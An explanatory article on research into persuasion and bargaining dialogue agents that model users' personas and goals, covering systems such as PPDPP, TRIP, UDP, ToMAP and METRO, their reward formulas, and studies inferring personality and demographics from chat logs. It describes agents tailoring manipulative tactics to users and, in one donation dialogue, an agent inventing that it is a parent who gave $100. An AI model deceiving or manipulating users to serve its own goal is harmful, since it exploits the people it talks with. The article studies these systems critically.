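# Dialogue agents that tailor their strategy to the user for their own ends, and the risk of manipulation

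## What is a non-collaborative dialogue agent, and how is its success measured?

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with a person, now usually using a large language model (a system that has learned to write by processing large amounts of text). Most dialogue agents help the user do what the user wants, such as find a flight. In a non-collaborative dialogue, the agent's goal conflicts with the user's. The agent might be trying to buy the user's bicycle for less than the user hopes to get, or to get a donation from someone who hadn't planned to give one.

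The two sides in a non-collaborative dialogue are in conflict but still aim to reach an agreement, and each tries to tilt it in its own favor (Zhou, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2019, *Augmenting Non-Collaborative Dialog Systems with Explicit Semantic and Strategic Dialog History*). The label is morally neutral. *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2023) lists agents that deceive attackers alongside those that haggle or raise funds, and few people would object to a program that wastes a scammer's time.

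A non-collaborative agent's behaviour has to be read differently from a booking assistant's. Li, Qian and colleagues (2019) point out in *End-to-End Trainable Non-Collaborative Dialog System* that people who negotiate or persuade use social talk to build rapport and trust, which advance their goals. A friendly remark from such an agent may therefore be a move towards its own goal. Researchers call a named type of move, such as an emotional appeal or a counter-offer, a dialogue strategy.

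### Two test tasks

Price bargaining is one of two tasks that dominate this research. For *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He, Chen and colleagues hired online workers to play buyer and seller, using 1,402 real postings from the classified-ads site Craigslist. Both players saw the listing price, and the buyer also got a private target of 50, 70 or 90% of that price. The resulting dataset, CraigslistBargain, contains 6,682 typed conversations.

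In one dialogue, a ten-year-old television is listed at $275, and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer says the price is a little high for its age and offers $150. The seller lowers the price to $245 and adds free delivery. The buyer offers $225 with delivery included, and the seller accepts. Other players exaggerated the quality of the goods or cited a sick mother to get a better price. When researchers test an agent on this task today, the agent usually plays the buyer and the user plays the seller.

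The other task is charity persuasion. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired up online workers and asked one to persuade the other to donate part of the other's pay for the job to Save the Children. The person being persuaded knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. The researchers derived ten dialogue strategies from the 1,017 conversations. Seven are appeals, such as to logic, emotion or the charity's credibility, and three are types of question, such as asking whether the other person has children.

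In a sample conversation, the persuader first asks whether the other person cares about children's rights. The persuader then describes children killed and injured in Syria and promises to give some money too. In the end, each of them pledges 30 cents, their whole reward. In tests, the agent plays the persuader.

### The planner and the models around it

An agent for these tasks has to decide what to do and then how to say it. He et al. split these decisions between two components, one that picked a move such as "propose 150 dollars" and another that turned the move into a sentence. They did this because when they trained a single network to produce words directly and rewarded it for good prices, three stock sentences came to make up 82% of everything it wrote.

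Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, carried that split over to modern language models. Their system, PPDPP, is the one that much later work builds on or tries to beat. It has four parts:

- A strategy planner, which is a small language model (RoBERTa). It reads the conversation so far and picks the next move from a fixed menu. For bargaining there are eleven moves, among them asking a question, proposing a first price and proposing a counter-price.
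- A large language model, ChatGPT in the main experiments, which puts the move into words. Each move comes with a fixed instruction, for instance to propose a new price or price range, and the system pastes this into the model's prompt. The planner does not set the figure; the language model does.
- A user simulator, which is another copy of ChatGPT under instructions to play the seller.
- A judge, a third copy, which reads the conversation after each exchange and answers whether the two have reached a deal, and at what price. The system asks it ten times and averages the answers.

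The judge is used only during training, and in real use a person takes the simulated seller's place. Training changes only the planner and leaves ChatGPT as it is, so developers can move the agent to a new task by swapping the planner, without the expense of retraining ChatGPT.

The planner starts by imitating human conversations in which annotators have labelled each move. After that comes reinforcement learning, which means learning from a score instead of an answer key. Nobody tells the planner which move was right at turn three. It plays out a whole conversation against the simulated user, the conversation earns rewards, and the training procedure makes the moves in it more likely if the rewards were high and less likely if they were low. In symbols, each move *a*, made after a conversation so far *s*, changes the planner's adjustable numbers θ as follows:

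θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the planner gives to that move, and ∇ log π is the direction of change that would make the move more probable. R is the sum of rewards from that turn to the end of the conversation, and α is a small step size. Deng and colleagues applied this update over a thousand practice conversations.

A planner is useful because language models learn to follow instructions and accommodate the user, which puts them at a disadvantage when bargaining. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT without a planner revealed its budget at the start, stuck to it, and got no deal.

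### What the scores count

The usual measures include success rate and average turns. The success rate is the share of conversations in which the agent reaches its goal within a turn limit, typically eight or ten turns. The goal is a deal in bargaining, and in the charity task it is for the simulated user to answer yes to a question about donating. The average number of turns measures speed, so lower is better.

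Closing a deal is not much of an achievement for a buyer, who can always pay the full price, so bargaining needs a third number, the sale-to-list ratio:

sale-to-list ratio = (deal price − seller's target) / (buyer's target − seller's target)

*Strength Lies in Differences!* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample scenario in which a seller wants 285 dollars for a road bicycle and the buyer wants to pay 142. If the bicycle sells for 200, the ratio is (200 − 285) / (142 − 285), or −85 / −143, which is about 0.59. This means the buyer has moved the price 59% of the way from the seller's target to their own. The score would be 0 for a sale at 285 and 1 for a sale at 142. A conversation with no deal also scores 0, so this measure treats walking away as just as bad as paying full price.

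The ratio is also the reward in training. Each turn without a deal subtracts 0.1, so if the bicycle sells for 200 on the fourth turn, the buyer's opening move receives 0.59 minus 0.3, or 0.29 (ignoring a negligible discount on later rewards). A conversation that runs out of turns receives a penalty of up to 1.

Success rate and ratio can move in opposite directions. In Deng and colleagues' tests, plain ChatGPT reached a deal in 38% of negotiations, with an average ratio of 0.16. A planner trained only by imitation reached a deal in 66%, with a ratio of 0.23. Reinforcement learning then raised the ratio to 0.34 but lowered the success rate to 61%, because sellers become less willing to agree as the buyer pushes harder for a lower price.

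In an extreme case, He et al. (2018) trained a bot only to get the best price. It refused to compromise and reached a deal in 22% of its chats with people, compared with 91% for pairs of humans. The bot had trained with a simulated partner that gave in after a few rounds of stubbornness, but people got annoyed instead.

Newer results suggest that deal rate alone is an even weaker measure of success. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models bargain with a programmed counterpart whose hidden limits the researchers knew. Twelve of the models closed more than 93% of possible deals, but their share of the money at stake ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. The model with the highest deal rate took the smallest share of the twelve.

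Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. *METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same two tasks and three measures, and included PPDPP as one of its baselines. In its simulated bargaining, PPDPP closed 25% of deals, compared with the 61% its developers had reported. The rate depends heavily on who or what plays the seller.

These metrics all measure whether the agent achieves its goal, not whether the outcome is good for the user. In bargaining, a higher ratio means a worse deal for the user. In the charity task, a yes counts as a success whether or not the user can afford the donation or later regrets it. A yes doesn't always bring the charity money, either. Of the 236 people in Wang and colleagues' data who agreed to donate during the chat, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. TERMS-Bench is far more detailed, but its headline measures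 also leave out how the other side fares.

Success could be measured differently. He and colleagues computed a fairness score, the gap between what the two sides got, but it is not one of the three standard measures. Deng and colleagues also trained PPDPP for emotional support and language tutoring, where the agent is judged on whether the patient's problem is solved or the student has translated the sentence. In these two cases, the agent's score roughly matches the user's interest. The training method is the same across all the tasks, but the available moves, the roles, and the question put to the judge differ.

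### One planner against many personas

Deng and colleagues trained and tested PPDPP against one kind of simulated user, a seller played by ChatGPT with no particular personality. In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang and colleagues tested it against more varied users. They wrote 300 personas, each combining one of the "Big Five" personality traits with one of four decision-making styles, and told the simulated users to resist in ways that fitted their persona, for instance by stalling or by doubting the charity. They then compared PPDPP with the same language model without a planner.

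On average PPDPP won easily. It closed 59% of deals against 44%, and got a yes to donating in 32% of conversations against 9%. The averages hide a wide spread, as this selection from Zhang and colleagues shows:

| Simulated user's trait or style | Deals closed by PPDPP | Lead over unplanned model | Donations agreed with PPDPP | Lead over unplanned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 76% | +23 points | 47% | +34 points |
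| Conscientiousness | 69% | +25 | 39% | +33 |
| Agreeableness | 40% | +1 | 18% | +12 |
| Neuroticism | 31% | −2 | 12% | +2 |
| Behavioural style | 78% | +25 | 53% | +37 |
| Directive style | 41% | +5 | 12% | −2 |

Across all 45 comparisons (five scores for each of nine traits and styles), PPDPP's lead over the unplanned model was negligible in about 18%, and PPDPP did worse in about 9%. "Negligible" is defined by a 5% cut-off, not a statistical test. The losses are only two or three points each and could be noise, but the disappearance of a 20- or 30-point lead is harder to attribute to noise.

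Zhang and colleagues ran this test to support their own tailored planner, TRIP, so they had a reason to look for weak spots. The personas also may not behave like the people they describe. Among Wang and colleagues' human participants, more agreeable people were more likely to donate, but the agreeable simulated users were among the hardest to persuade.

Still, the diagnosis is plausible. PPDPP plans from the conversation alone, without explicitly estimating what sort of person the user is, and it learned against a single simulated user. In one pair of example conversations, a simulated user with the openness persona asks what percentage of the money goes to the children, and PPDPP sensibly answers with an appeal to the charity's credibility. A user with the neuroticism persona says they have their own children to support, and PPDPP makes the same kind of appeal, assuring them that Save the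 Children is open about its finances.

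## How does an agent work out what kind of user it faces?

An agent that adapts to people needs some running estimate of the person it is talking to, which researchers call a user model. Such an estimate can hold quite different things. For the seller of the road bicycle, it might hold:

- stable traits, such as whether the seller is anxious or sociable. These will be the same next week.
- current goals, such as the lowest price the seller will take.
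- attitudes to particular claims, for instance how far the seller agrees that the frame is worn.
- the likely next move, such as a refusal, a question or a lower price.

Traits are the least directly useful thing for a buyer to know about a seller. Knowing that the seller is anxious helps only as a hint about what the seller will accept or say next. Traits are also hard to infer from a short chat because few people state them, whereas a seller's offers tend to reveal their price limit. The designs below differ mainly in what they estimate and in whether the component that makes the estimate was trained.

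### Describing the user in words

TRIP, the planner that Zhang and colleagues built after finding that PPDPP did badly with some personas, estimates goals and next moves. On each turn it works like this:

1. The system sends the conversation so far, D, to a language model (GPT-3.5) and asks it, as an expert in bargaining or charity persuasion, to infer the other side's mental states and future actions.
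2. The model answers in free text. One part, M, describes what the user wants to achieve, such as a target price, or whether they mean to donate. The other part, F, describes what the user will probably bring up next.
3. The strategy planner, a small language model called BERT, reads M, F and D together and gives every strategy on its menu a probability, π(*a* | M, F, D).
4. As in PPDPP, the fixed instruction for that strategy goes to the language model that writes the reply.

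PPDPP has no equivalent of the first two steps. M and F contain no information about the user that wasn't already in D, but GPT-3.5 interprets that information for the planner. A small planner may not infer much from a remark about having children to feed, but it can use a sentence explaining that the user feels unable to afford a donation.

TRIP never receives the simulated user's persona label. The simulator's prompt might describe a 28-year-old software developer who is curious and decides analytically, but TRIP receives only the simulator's messages. This restriction is sensible because real users don't come with labels. It also means that TRIP doesn't sort users into types such as "neurotic". If it treats two personas differently, this is because they talked differently.

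As with PPDPP, training changes only the planner, and the reward depends on the deal or the donation, so nothing in the procedure makes M and F more accurate. The planner can earn the same reward from a wrong description of the user as from a right one, provided it leads to a successful strategy.

### Two donation dialogues

Zhang and colleagues published the first three rounds of two conversations in which TRIP asks for a donation to Save the Children, along with PPDPP's replies to the same remarks.

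The first user has the openness persona. The user hasn't heard of the charity and asks TRIP to say more. TRIP makes a logical appeal, listing education, healthcare and other services. The user then asks what percentage of the money goes to the children, and doubts that it will end up in the right place. The researchers class this as source derogation, a strategy of resisting by doubting the organisation. TRIP's planner chooses an emotion appeal, and TRIP replies that it understands the concern and that the charity is highly reputable, with over 100 years of work behind it.

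The second user has the neuroticism persona. TRIP opens with the same question and mentions that the charity fights poverty. This user hasn't heard of it either, but says it's none of their business and that other people are richer. TRIP responds with a personal question, asking how much the user spends each day on extras like coffee. The user says they have their own children to support, which the researchers class as self-pity. TRIP's planner then chooses a personal story, and the agent claims to be a parent too and to have given $100.

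PPDPP relied on the charity's credibility with both users, while TRIP varied its approach. Zhang and colleagues interpret this variation as tailoring to personality, citing research that open people are easily moved by emotion and neurotic people by the experiences of others.

A simpler explanation is that the agent was responding to the different objections the two users had raised by the third round. A remark about supporting one's own children invites an answer from a fellow parent, whatever the speaker's personality. Separating the two explanations would require having two personas voice the same objection and seeing whether the agent replied differently. The published dialogues contain no such pair, and they omit the M and F behind each choice.

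The dialogues also show that the planner controls the words only loosely. The "emotion appeal" contains little emotion and is really a credibility appeal, much like PPDPP's. Neither agent answers the question about the percentage. The instruction for the personal story is only to give an example of someone's donation, or of a person who benefited. The language model made up the children and the $100 donation that it claims as its own. Whether such a story amounts to manipulation is a question for a later section.

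Zhang and colleagues also looked for tailoring across many conversations, because two dialogues can only illustrate it. They turned each conversation's sequence of strategies into a point in space and measured the distances between points. The distance between TRIP's sequences averaged 16.1 for users with the same persona and 20.3 for users with different ones. PPDPP's averages were 19.4 and 17.3. By this measure, TRIP's strategies varied less than PPDPP's across similar users and more across dissimilar ones.

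### Guessing a persona, then a reaction

In *Simulating Before Planning*, He and Liu (2025) doubt TRIP's first step, arguing that a general-purpose language model is bad at perceiving user traits when it has only a prompt to go on. Their system, UDP, instead uses trained components to estimate the persona directly. For the charity task, they defined 16 personas, each well-off or short of money, compassionate or dismissive, rational or emotional, and easy or hard to win over.

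UDP first guesses which of 16 personas the user has. Its method comes from diffusion models, which are best known for generating images by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time. UDP uses the same process to produce a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a persona. The vector is pure noise before the user says anything. Removing all the noise takes 1,000 steps and a conversation lasts at most ten turns, so UDP runs 100 steps after each user reply, guided by everything the user has said so far.

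The system can guess the user's persona after each reply. It takes the current vector, subtracts the noise that the network estimates is still in it, and rescales the result. It then picks the closest of the 16 stored persona vectors. He and Liu trained the network as an ordinary classifier, on 800 simulated conversations for which they knew the right answers, although the gradual denoising resembles the way people get to know somebody.

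Next, UDP predicts how the user would react to each strategy it could choose. It treats the conversation as a Brownian bridge, which is a random path with both ends fixed. One can picture a particle that drifts about at random but has to leave from one known point and arrive at another on time. Its position is most uncertain halfway. In UDP, the path starts from a blank and ends at the guessed persona, on the assumption that users of one persona move through a conversation in similar ways. The expected reaction on turn *t* is a weighted average:

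expected reaction = [(T − *t*) · (*r* + *a*) + *p*] / (T − *t* + 1)

Here T is the maximum number of turns, and the vectors *r*, *a* and *p* represent the user's last reply, the strategy under consideration and the guessed persona. If T is ten, the last reply and the strategy together carry 8/9 of the weight on turn two, and the persona carries 1/9. By turn nine the split is even. Oddly, the strategy's weight drops to zero on turn ten, so the predicted reaction is the same whatever the agent does.

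UDP predicts the user's reply as a vector rather than as text. During training, He and Liu rewarded predictions that were close to the vector of the simulated user's actual reply and far from the vectors of other replies.

Last, the planner chooses a strategy. It merges the conversation and the guessed persona into one vector, pairs each strategy with its predicted reaction, scores how well each pair fits, and converts the scores into probabilities. Reinforcement learning adjusts only this step, while the persona guesser and the reaction predictor stay fixed.

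To support their doubts about prompting, He and Liu replaced their trained persona guesser with ChatGPT and had it name the persona after every turn. The trained guesser did clearly better, and its guesses improved as the conversation went on, particularly in a second task, emotional support. ChatGPT's guesses did not improve, and in emotional support they got worse.

This comparison is weaker evidence about language models than it might seem, because the network had 800 labelled conversations to learn from and ChatGPT had none. He and Liu acknowledge that a large language model could do as well or better with training, at a higher cost. TRIP uses its language model to infer what the user wants and will do next, which may well be easier than identifying a persona.

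The simulated users were also unusually easy to classify, because they fit their profiles more consistently than most real people fit a one-word description. Annotators who compared the charity conversations with the profiles behind them judged the user's income to be consistent with the profile in 95.8% of cases, the decision style in 96.3% and the compassionate or dismissive attitude in all of them.

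He and Liu's results also cast doubt on how much TRIP tailors its strategies. They measured how much each agent's mix of strategies differed between personas, with 0 meaning the mixes were identical. In the charity task, UDP scored 0.193 and TRIP only 0.033, which is hard to reconcile with what Zhang and colleagues reported. PPDPP, which has no user model, scored highest, at 0.212. But PPDPP's mix also varied a lot between users with the *same* persona (0.146, against 0.052 for UDP), so some of its variation between personas was probably noise. The two teams used different personas, language models and distance measures, and any of these could explain the disagreement. At the least, TRIP's tailoring seems to depend on the test.

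### Estimating agreement with objections

A persuader doesn't need a theory of the listener's personality if it can tell which objections the listener takes seriously. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) takes this approach. Its persuader is a small language model with 3 billion parameters that argues for one side of a controversial question. The listener is another language model, which starts out opposed. The setup has no personas and no menu of strategies.

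Before each turn, the system prompts the persuader model for reasons why someone might hold the opposite view, and keeps three of them. A separate, trained component then estimates how far the listener currently agrees with each reason. It converts the conversation and the reason into vectors, and a small network sorts the combination into one of five levels, from disagreement to agreement.

Han and colleagues give an example from a debate about the office of US vice president, in which the persuader stresses the drawbacks of the position. The system estimates how much the listener agrees with three objections: that the vice president takes over if the president dies (7 out of 8), casts the deciding vote in the Senate (4 out of 8), and supports the president and represents the country (8 out of 8). The objection about the Senate vote therefore looks like the easiest to rebut. All three objections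 and their scores go into the persuader's prompt. The persuader first writes a plan that the listener doesn't see, and then its argument.

The persuader learned to use this information through reinforcement learning. In training, the listener rates its agreement with the claim from 0 to 4, and separately rates its agreement with the opposite claim. Han and colleagues ask for both because language models sometimes agree with a statement and also with its negation. The two ratings give one score between 0 and 1:

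S = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

The reward for a turn depends on the score before it and the score after the listener has replied:

reward = (S after − S before) / (1 − S before), if the score rose

reward = (S after − S before) / S before, if the score fell

The first formula gives the share of the remaining distance that the persuader covered. If a sceptical listener moves from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. If a nearly convinced listener moves from 0.75 to 0.875, the shift is half as large, but the reward is 0.125 / 0.25, or 0.5. Han and colleagues designed it this way because they consider nearly convinced listeners the hardest to move further. If a listener slips from 0.5 to 0.25, the reward is -0.5. Smaller terms discourage repetition, excessive length and bad formatting.

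This training only works with a listener that rates its own opinion after every message. People won't do that in an ordinary conversation, so the estimator infers their opinion instead. On test conversations, it picked the exact level 59.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for GPT-4o with only a prompt. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 21.7%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

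These figures support He and Liu's complaint about prompting, and they have the same limitation. The estimator learned from 25,300 examples of a single listener, the model Qwen2.5-7B, which states its views in full paragraphs. A person who says "hm, maybe" gives it less information. Still, an estimator that is wrong two times in five seems to be good enough for persuasion. When Han and colleagues replaced the estimates with the listener's true attitudes, the persuader's success hardly changed, but it fell when they removed the estimates.

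### Borrowing from past conversations

METRO, the 2026 system by Yang and colleagues, looks for past conversations that resemble the current one and suggests what worked in them, without building an explicit model of the user. The past conversations are human ones from the CraigslistBargain and *Persuasion for Good* datasets. METRO also takes many of its strategies from these conversations, whereas TRIP and UDP rely on lists of strategies that people wrote.

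To prepare, a language model labels every move by the buyer or persuader and uses the other side's next reply to judge whether the move worked. The model writes a more general version of each successful move, such as eliciting empathy to deepen engagement, and for each failed move it writes a warning against using it in that situation. The system then splits each transcript at every turn, separating what the two people had said so far from the moves that followed, and groups the earlier parts that have similar text.

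METRO turns each group into a tree, with the situation as the root and the sequences of moves that people made from there as the branches. One branch might start with information about donating, move to a small request that prepares for a larger one, and end with an emotional appeal. METRO ranks the branches by how those conversations ended, lowers the rank of those that occur only a few times, and discards the weakest.

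In a live conversation, METRO finds the tree whose root best matches the text so far. A language model adapts the tree's contents to that conversation, producing a suggestion for the next message and a longer-term plan, and then writes the reply. These steps don't require training a planner.

The user's character affects the agent's strategy only through the user's words. If a user sounds like an earlier reluctant donor, the agent uses the strategy that worked on that donor, even if the two are reluctant for different reasons. The method also depends on whose dialogues it copies. Yang and colleagues call the transcripts expert dialogues, but acknowledge that the speakers were probably ordinary users rather than professional negotiators or fundraisers.

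Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, instead collected 31 strategies by hand from social psychology, behavioural economics and communication theory. These include time pressure, scarcity, and "door in the face", where a large request that the user will refuse comes before a smaller one. A single prompt tells GPT-4o to interpret the conversation, choose a strategy and write the reply. The system has no user model beyond what GPT-4o notes about the user while doing this. Separate components for reading the user may become unnecessary as language models improve, although the weak results for prompted models in the UDP and ToMAP tests suggest that models of that time still needed them.

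### How much ordinary chat gives away

UDP and ToMAP measured accuracy on simulated users, for whom a prompt or a model's own rating supplies the right answer. Research on real people has mostly covered traits, with mixed results.

The test closest to the prompting approach gave discouraging results. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had three language models read transcripts of interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The models estimated how each person had scored on a ten-question version of the Big Five personality test. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with people's own answers, and 0 would mean no relation. The best correlation was 0.27 for any single question and 0.25 for a whole trait. Asking a model to reason step by step didn't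 make it more accurate.

When Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times, though, it gave nearly the same scores each time. An agent built on such a model would therefore keep misjudging the same people, and a developer who checked only for consistency would miss the errors.

The amount of text mattered too. With about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens, the best rose to about 0.22. In the first donation dialogue, the user with the openness persona had written fewer than thirty words, excluding greetings, when TRIP chose its emotion appeal. An agent could have learned almost nothing about a real person's personality from so little text.

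Some of the weakness may come from the test, a rough measure with only two questions per trait. The models were also not the strongest available in 2025. The best of the three, GPT-4.1 Mini, was a lightweight version.

Other studies got better results under easier conditions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people each hold 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers designed the opening questions to bring out particular traits, for instance by asking about a recent mistake and how the person dealt with it. A second model then scored each person's traits from all 20 transcripts. The correlations between these scores and the results of a 50-question personality test ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, so the scores accounted for roughly 14% to 34% of the differences in people's test results.

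Matšenas and colleagues found no significant difference between the average scores from the chat and the questionnaire for three of the traits. They call the two methods statistically equivalent for these traits, which is too strong a claim because, as they partly concede, a real difference could easily go undetected with only 33 people. Participants also rated the chat-based profile as accurate as the questionnaire-based one, at about 4 out of 5 for both. This result is more interesting for persuasion, because a profile can feel right to the person it describes while being only moderately accurate.

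Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, also report agreement between the scores from seven commercial models and people's own answers. The models scored spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries, in which people talk freely about themselves. People seldom do so when selling something like a bicycle, but an agent could try to draw them out by asking questions. TRIP already has a pretext for this because its menu includes personal questions, though its planner picks them to win donations rather than to learn about the user.

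Everyday chatbot messages probably reveal more about a person than a sales chat does, but less than a diary. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected real chat logs to find out how much they reveal, in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that 668 ChatGPT users from the United States and Britain shared more than 62,000 chats, and that a model trained on them predicted traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability with up to 60% accuracy. How impressive that top figure is depends on how many levels of each trait the model had to choose between.

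Models do better with demographic facts than with personality. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that a filter flagged as stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked the language model Llama 3.3 to infer age, gender and country from the rest. Its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

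The first 5% of a user's history contained most of the information about country and gender. But the histories averaged around a thousand messages, so 5% is about fifty, several times what a user says in a ten-turn negotiation. A company that keeps a customer's old conversations has far more information about them than a bargaining bot has about a stranger. The company may not need to infer much either, since 34.5% of all the messages, before any filtering, contained personal information that users had volunteered.

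The errors followed a pattern. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's explanations and found four stereotypes behind many of its guesses: it associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with young people. The model mistook half of the women for men. It misplaced about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often as Americans or Britons, and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A sales agent that relied on these guesses would adapt quite well to users who fit the stereotypes, but it could easily pitch to a female programmer in Lahore as if she were an American man.

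## How does training against many simulated users make a strategy general?

A user model only helps an agent that has learned to treat different users differently, which it can't learn by practising with one kind of user. If the simulated seller always gives in after two low offers, the agent learns to make two low offers to every seller. The 2018 bot that refused to compromise had learned something similar from its simulated partner, and it annoyed the people it later bargained with.

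This is overfitting, in which a system learns the quirks of its practice material instead of the task. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent it by training TRIP against many different simulated users, a method they call population-based training.

### Why one simulator is not enough

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from the conversations it has, and the simulated user strongly influences where those conversations go. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that a language model told to play a user tends to be predictable, cooperative and well organised. Real people phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An agent that practises only with orderly simulated users rarely encounters the situations real people would put it in, so it learns little about handling them.

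Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, measured how poorly a system trained with one simulated user can perform with others. The task was collaborative, helping users find a restaurant. Some simulators followed handwritten rules about what to say next, and others were neural networks trained on dialogues. A system trained with one of the neural simulators succeeded in 99% of its conversations with that simulator, but in only 30.5% and 23% of its conversations with two rule-based ones.

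They then trained systems on four simulators at once and tested all the systems on three simulators that none had trained on. People also held 50 conversations with each system.

| Simulator used in training | Success with three unseen simulators | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, fixed sentence templates | 80.7% | 76% |
| Rules, sentences retrieved from a collection | 92.3% | 84% |
| Neural network, fixed sentence templates | 72.3% | 34% |
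| Fine-tuned GPT model | 81.8% | 58% |
| All four, equally often | 93.4% | 92% |
| All four, hard ones more often | 94.7% | 92% |

Training with all four simulators worked better than training with any one of them, but the advantage over the best single simulator was only eight percentage points with people, or four conversations out of 50. That simulator was also the hardest to learn to deal with, so one demanding partner may provide much of the benefit of a group. But a developer who has only one simulator can't tell whether it will lead to 84% or 34%.

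### Building the population

Each of TRIP's simulated users is GPT-3.5 prompted with a persona, a list of ways to resist, and the conversation so far.

Each persona combines one of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) with one of four decision-making styles (directive, analytical, conceptual and behavioural), giving 20 categories. GPT-4 picks the combinations and writes a short description of a fictional person for each. The scheme is cruder than a personality test, which scores everyone on all five traits, because each simulated user has only one defining trait.

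The list of ways to resist is there because language models are reluctant to be difficult. Zhang and colleagues took it from research on how people fend off persuasion. It has eight labels, which the examples below illustrate:

| Resisting strategy | A seller of the road bicycle | A user asked for a donation |
|---|---|---|
| Source derogation | doubts that the buyer is serious | doubts that the money will reach children |
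| Counter-argument | says that similar bicycles sell for more | says that richer people should pay |
| Personal choice | will take less if the buyer collects it today | prefers to support a local charity |
| Information inquiry | asks how the buyer arrived at the offer | asks which countries the charity works in |
| Self-pity | needs the money for rent | has children to support |
| Hesitance | wants to wait and see who else is interested | might donate some other time |
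| Self-assertion | states that the price is final | refuses without giving a reason |
| Others | doesn't resist | doesn't resist |

In the charity task, the simulated user can also choose to donate.

The prompt instructs GPT-3.5 to stay in character but doesn't specify which of these strategies suit which persona. The variety in the population therefore depends on how GPT-3.5 associates personality with behavior, such as whether a neurotic seller is more likely to plead poverty or to stall.

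Every simulated donor is told to pretend to know little about Save the Children, start out reluctant to give, and donate if convinced. All simulated users are told to reply in one short sentence. TRIP therefore never practises with someone who already supports the charity, or who has read about it and objects to how it works.

Zhang and colleagues built 40 of these simulators for training, two for each category, and used 300 for testing.

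### A thousand practice conversations

Training goes as follows:

1. Like PPDPP's, the strategy planner starts by imitating labelled human conversations, here from CraigslistBargain and *Persuasion for Good*.
2. The system draws one of the 40 simulators at random, with each persona category about equally likely.
3. The agent and the simulated user talk for up to ten turns. After every turn, the system checks for success, by asking a judge model about the deal or the simulated user about donating.
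4. The conversation earns rewards, and the training procedure adjusts the planner.
5. The system draws another simulator and repeats the process, for 1,000 conversations in total.

As in PPDPP, the agent receives a reward equal to the sale-to-list ratio for a deal and −0.1 for each turn that leaves the conversation unresolved. It receives 1.0 for a donation and −1.0 for a failed conversation. These rewards add up to the return, R in the update rule.

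Suppose that a user agrees to donate on turn three. If the last turn earns only the reward for success or failure, without a further deduction of 0.1, the return for the opening move is

−0.1 − 0.1 + 1.0 = 0.8

If the user instead holds out for all ten turns, the return for the opening move is

9 × (−0.1) − 1.0 = −1.9

(TRIP also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.999 per turn, which changes these figures by roughly 0.01.)

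The update is the same as PPDPP's, except that TRIP's planner also reads M and F, the descriptions of what the user wants and will do next:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(*a* | M, F, D)

A return of 0.8 makes the planner more likely to open that way in similar conversations, while a return of −1.9 makes it less likely to, with an update more than twice as strong. Zhang and colleagues print the update rule with a minus sign where the plus should be, which would train the planner to lower its return. This is presumably a misprint, since their planner did improve. He, Liao and colleagues, who developed UDP, give the same kind of update with the correct sign.

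In bargaining, these rewards also determine how hard the agent haggles. Another turn increases the return only if it raises the sale-to-list ratio by more than 0.1. For the road bicycle, where the two targets are $143 apart, that means a price cut of more than $14.30. A deal at the seller's full price on turn ten has a return of −0.9, compared with −1.9 for no deal. The training therefore strongly favours making a deal, even though the sale-to-list measure scores both outcomes 0.

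The variety of simulated users affects the planner only through the mixture of returns, because nothing in the update refers to the population. Suppose that praising the charity's record works well on trusting users and badly on users who are short of money. A planner that practises only with trusting users will learn to praise the record every time. If it practises with both kinds, the same move earns 0.8 with trusting users and −1.9 with users who are short of money, so the planner does best if it can tell from the conversation which kind of user it is talking to.

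The agent could also learn a compromise that works tolerably on both kinds of user. A strategy can therefore become more general without becoming more tailored, and a higher average success rate doesn't show whether tailoring has increased.

### Slower at first, better later

Zhang and colleagues tracked the test performance of three planners over the 1,000 conversations. One planner practised with all 40 simulators, another with simulators from ten persona categories, and the third, PPDPP, with a single simulator. None had TRIP's user model, so the comparison tests the effect of the simulators they practised with.

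For about the first 400 conversations, the planners with varied partners learned more slowly and less stably than PPDPP. After about 500, the planner with 40 partners steadied and overtook the other two. PPDPP's performance eventually began to fall, which in bargaining happened after about 600 conversations.

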